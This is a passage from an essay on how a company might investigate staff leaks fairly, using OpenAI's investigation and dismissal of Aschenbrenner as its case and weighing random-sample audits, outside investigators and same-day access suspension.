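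To learn how common a breach is, the company would have to look for it among staff whom nobody suspects. A small random sample would be enough. If 40% of staff had broken the rule, a sample of 20 would include about eight who had, and the chance of it including none would be 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. The searches would still intrude on 20 people who weren't under suspicion, so the company should promise not to punish any breaches it finds, except serious leaks. Some managers will dislike this because they would know about breaches they had agreed to ignore.

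Independent investigators would have been most useful at the start, when somebody decided to question Aschenbrenner and read his files. An outside lawyer answering to a board committee would have had less reason to ask about his loyalty or what he was doing in November 2023. The lawyer could also have recorded what prompted the search, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Under its 2026 policy, OpenAI checks investigators for conflicts of interest. But the investigators are typically its own compliance, employee relations or security staff, and they agree on the outcome with a manager.

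Outside investigators are expensive and slow, they would need access to sensitive files, and the company would still be paying them. They would also need to investigate the right question. If OpenAI had asked an investigator only whether Aschenbrenner shared the document, the answer would have been yes, and he would still have been dismissed. The investigator might have prevented the dismissal if asked why the company was investigating him in particular.

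All of these checks take time, which a company may not have if it thinks someone is passing secrets to a rival. But it can suspend that person's access the same day and keep paying them until the checks are done.
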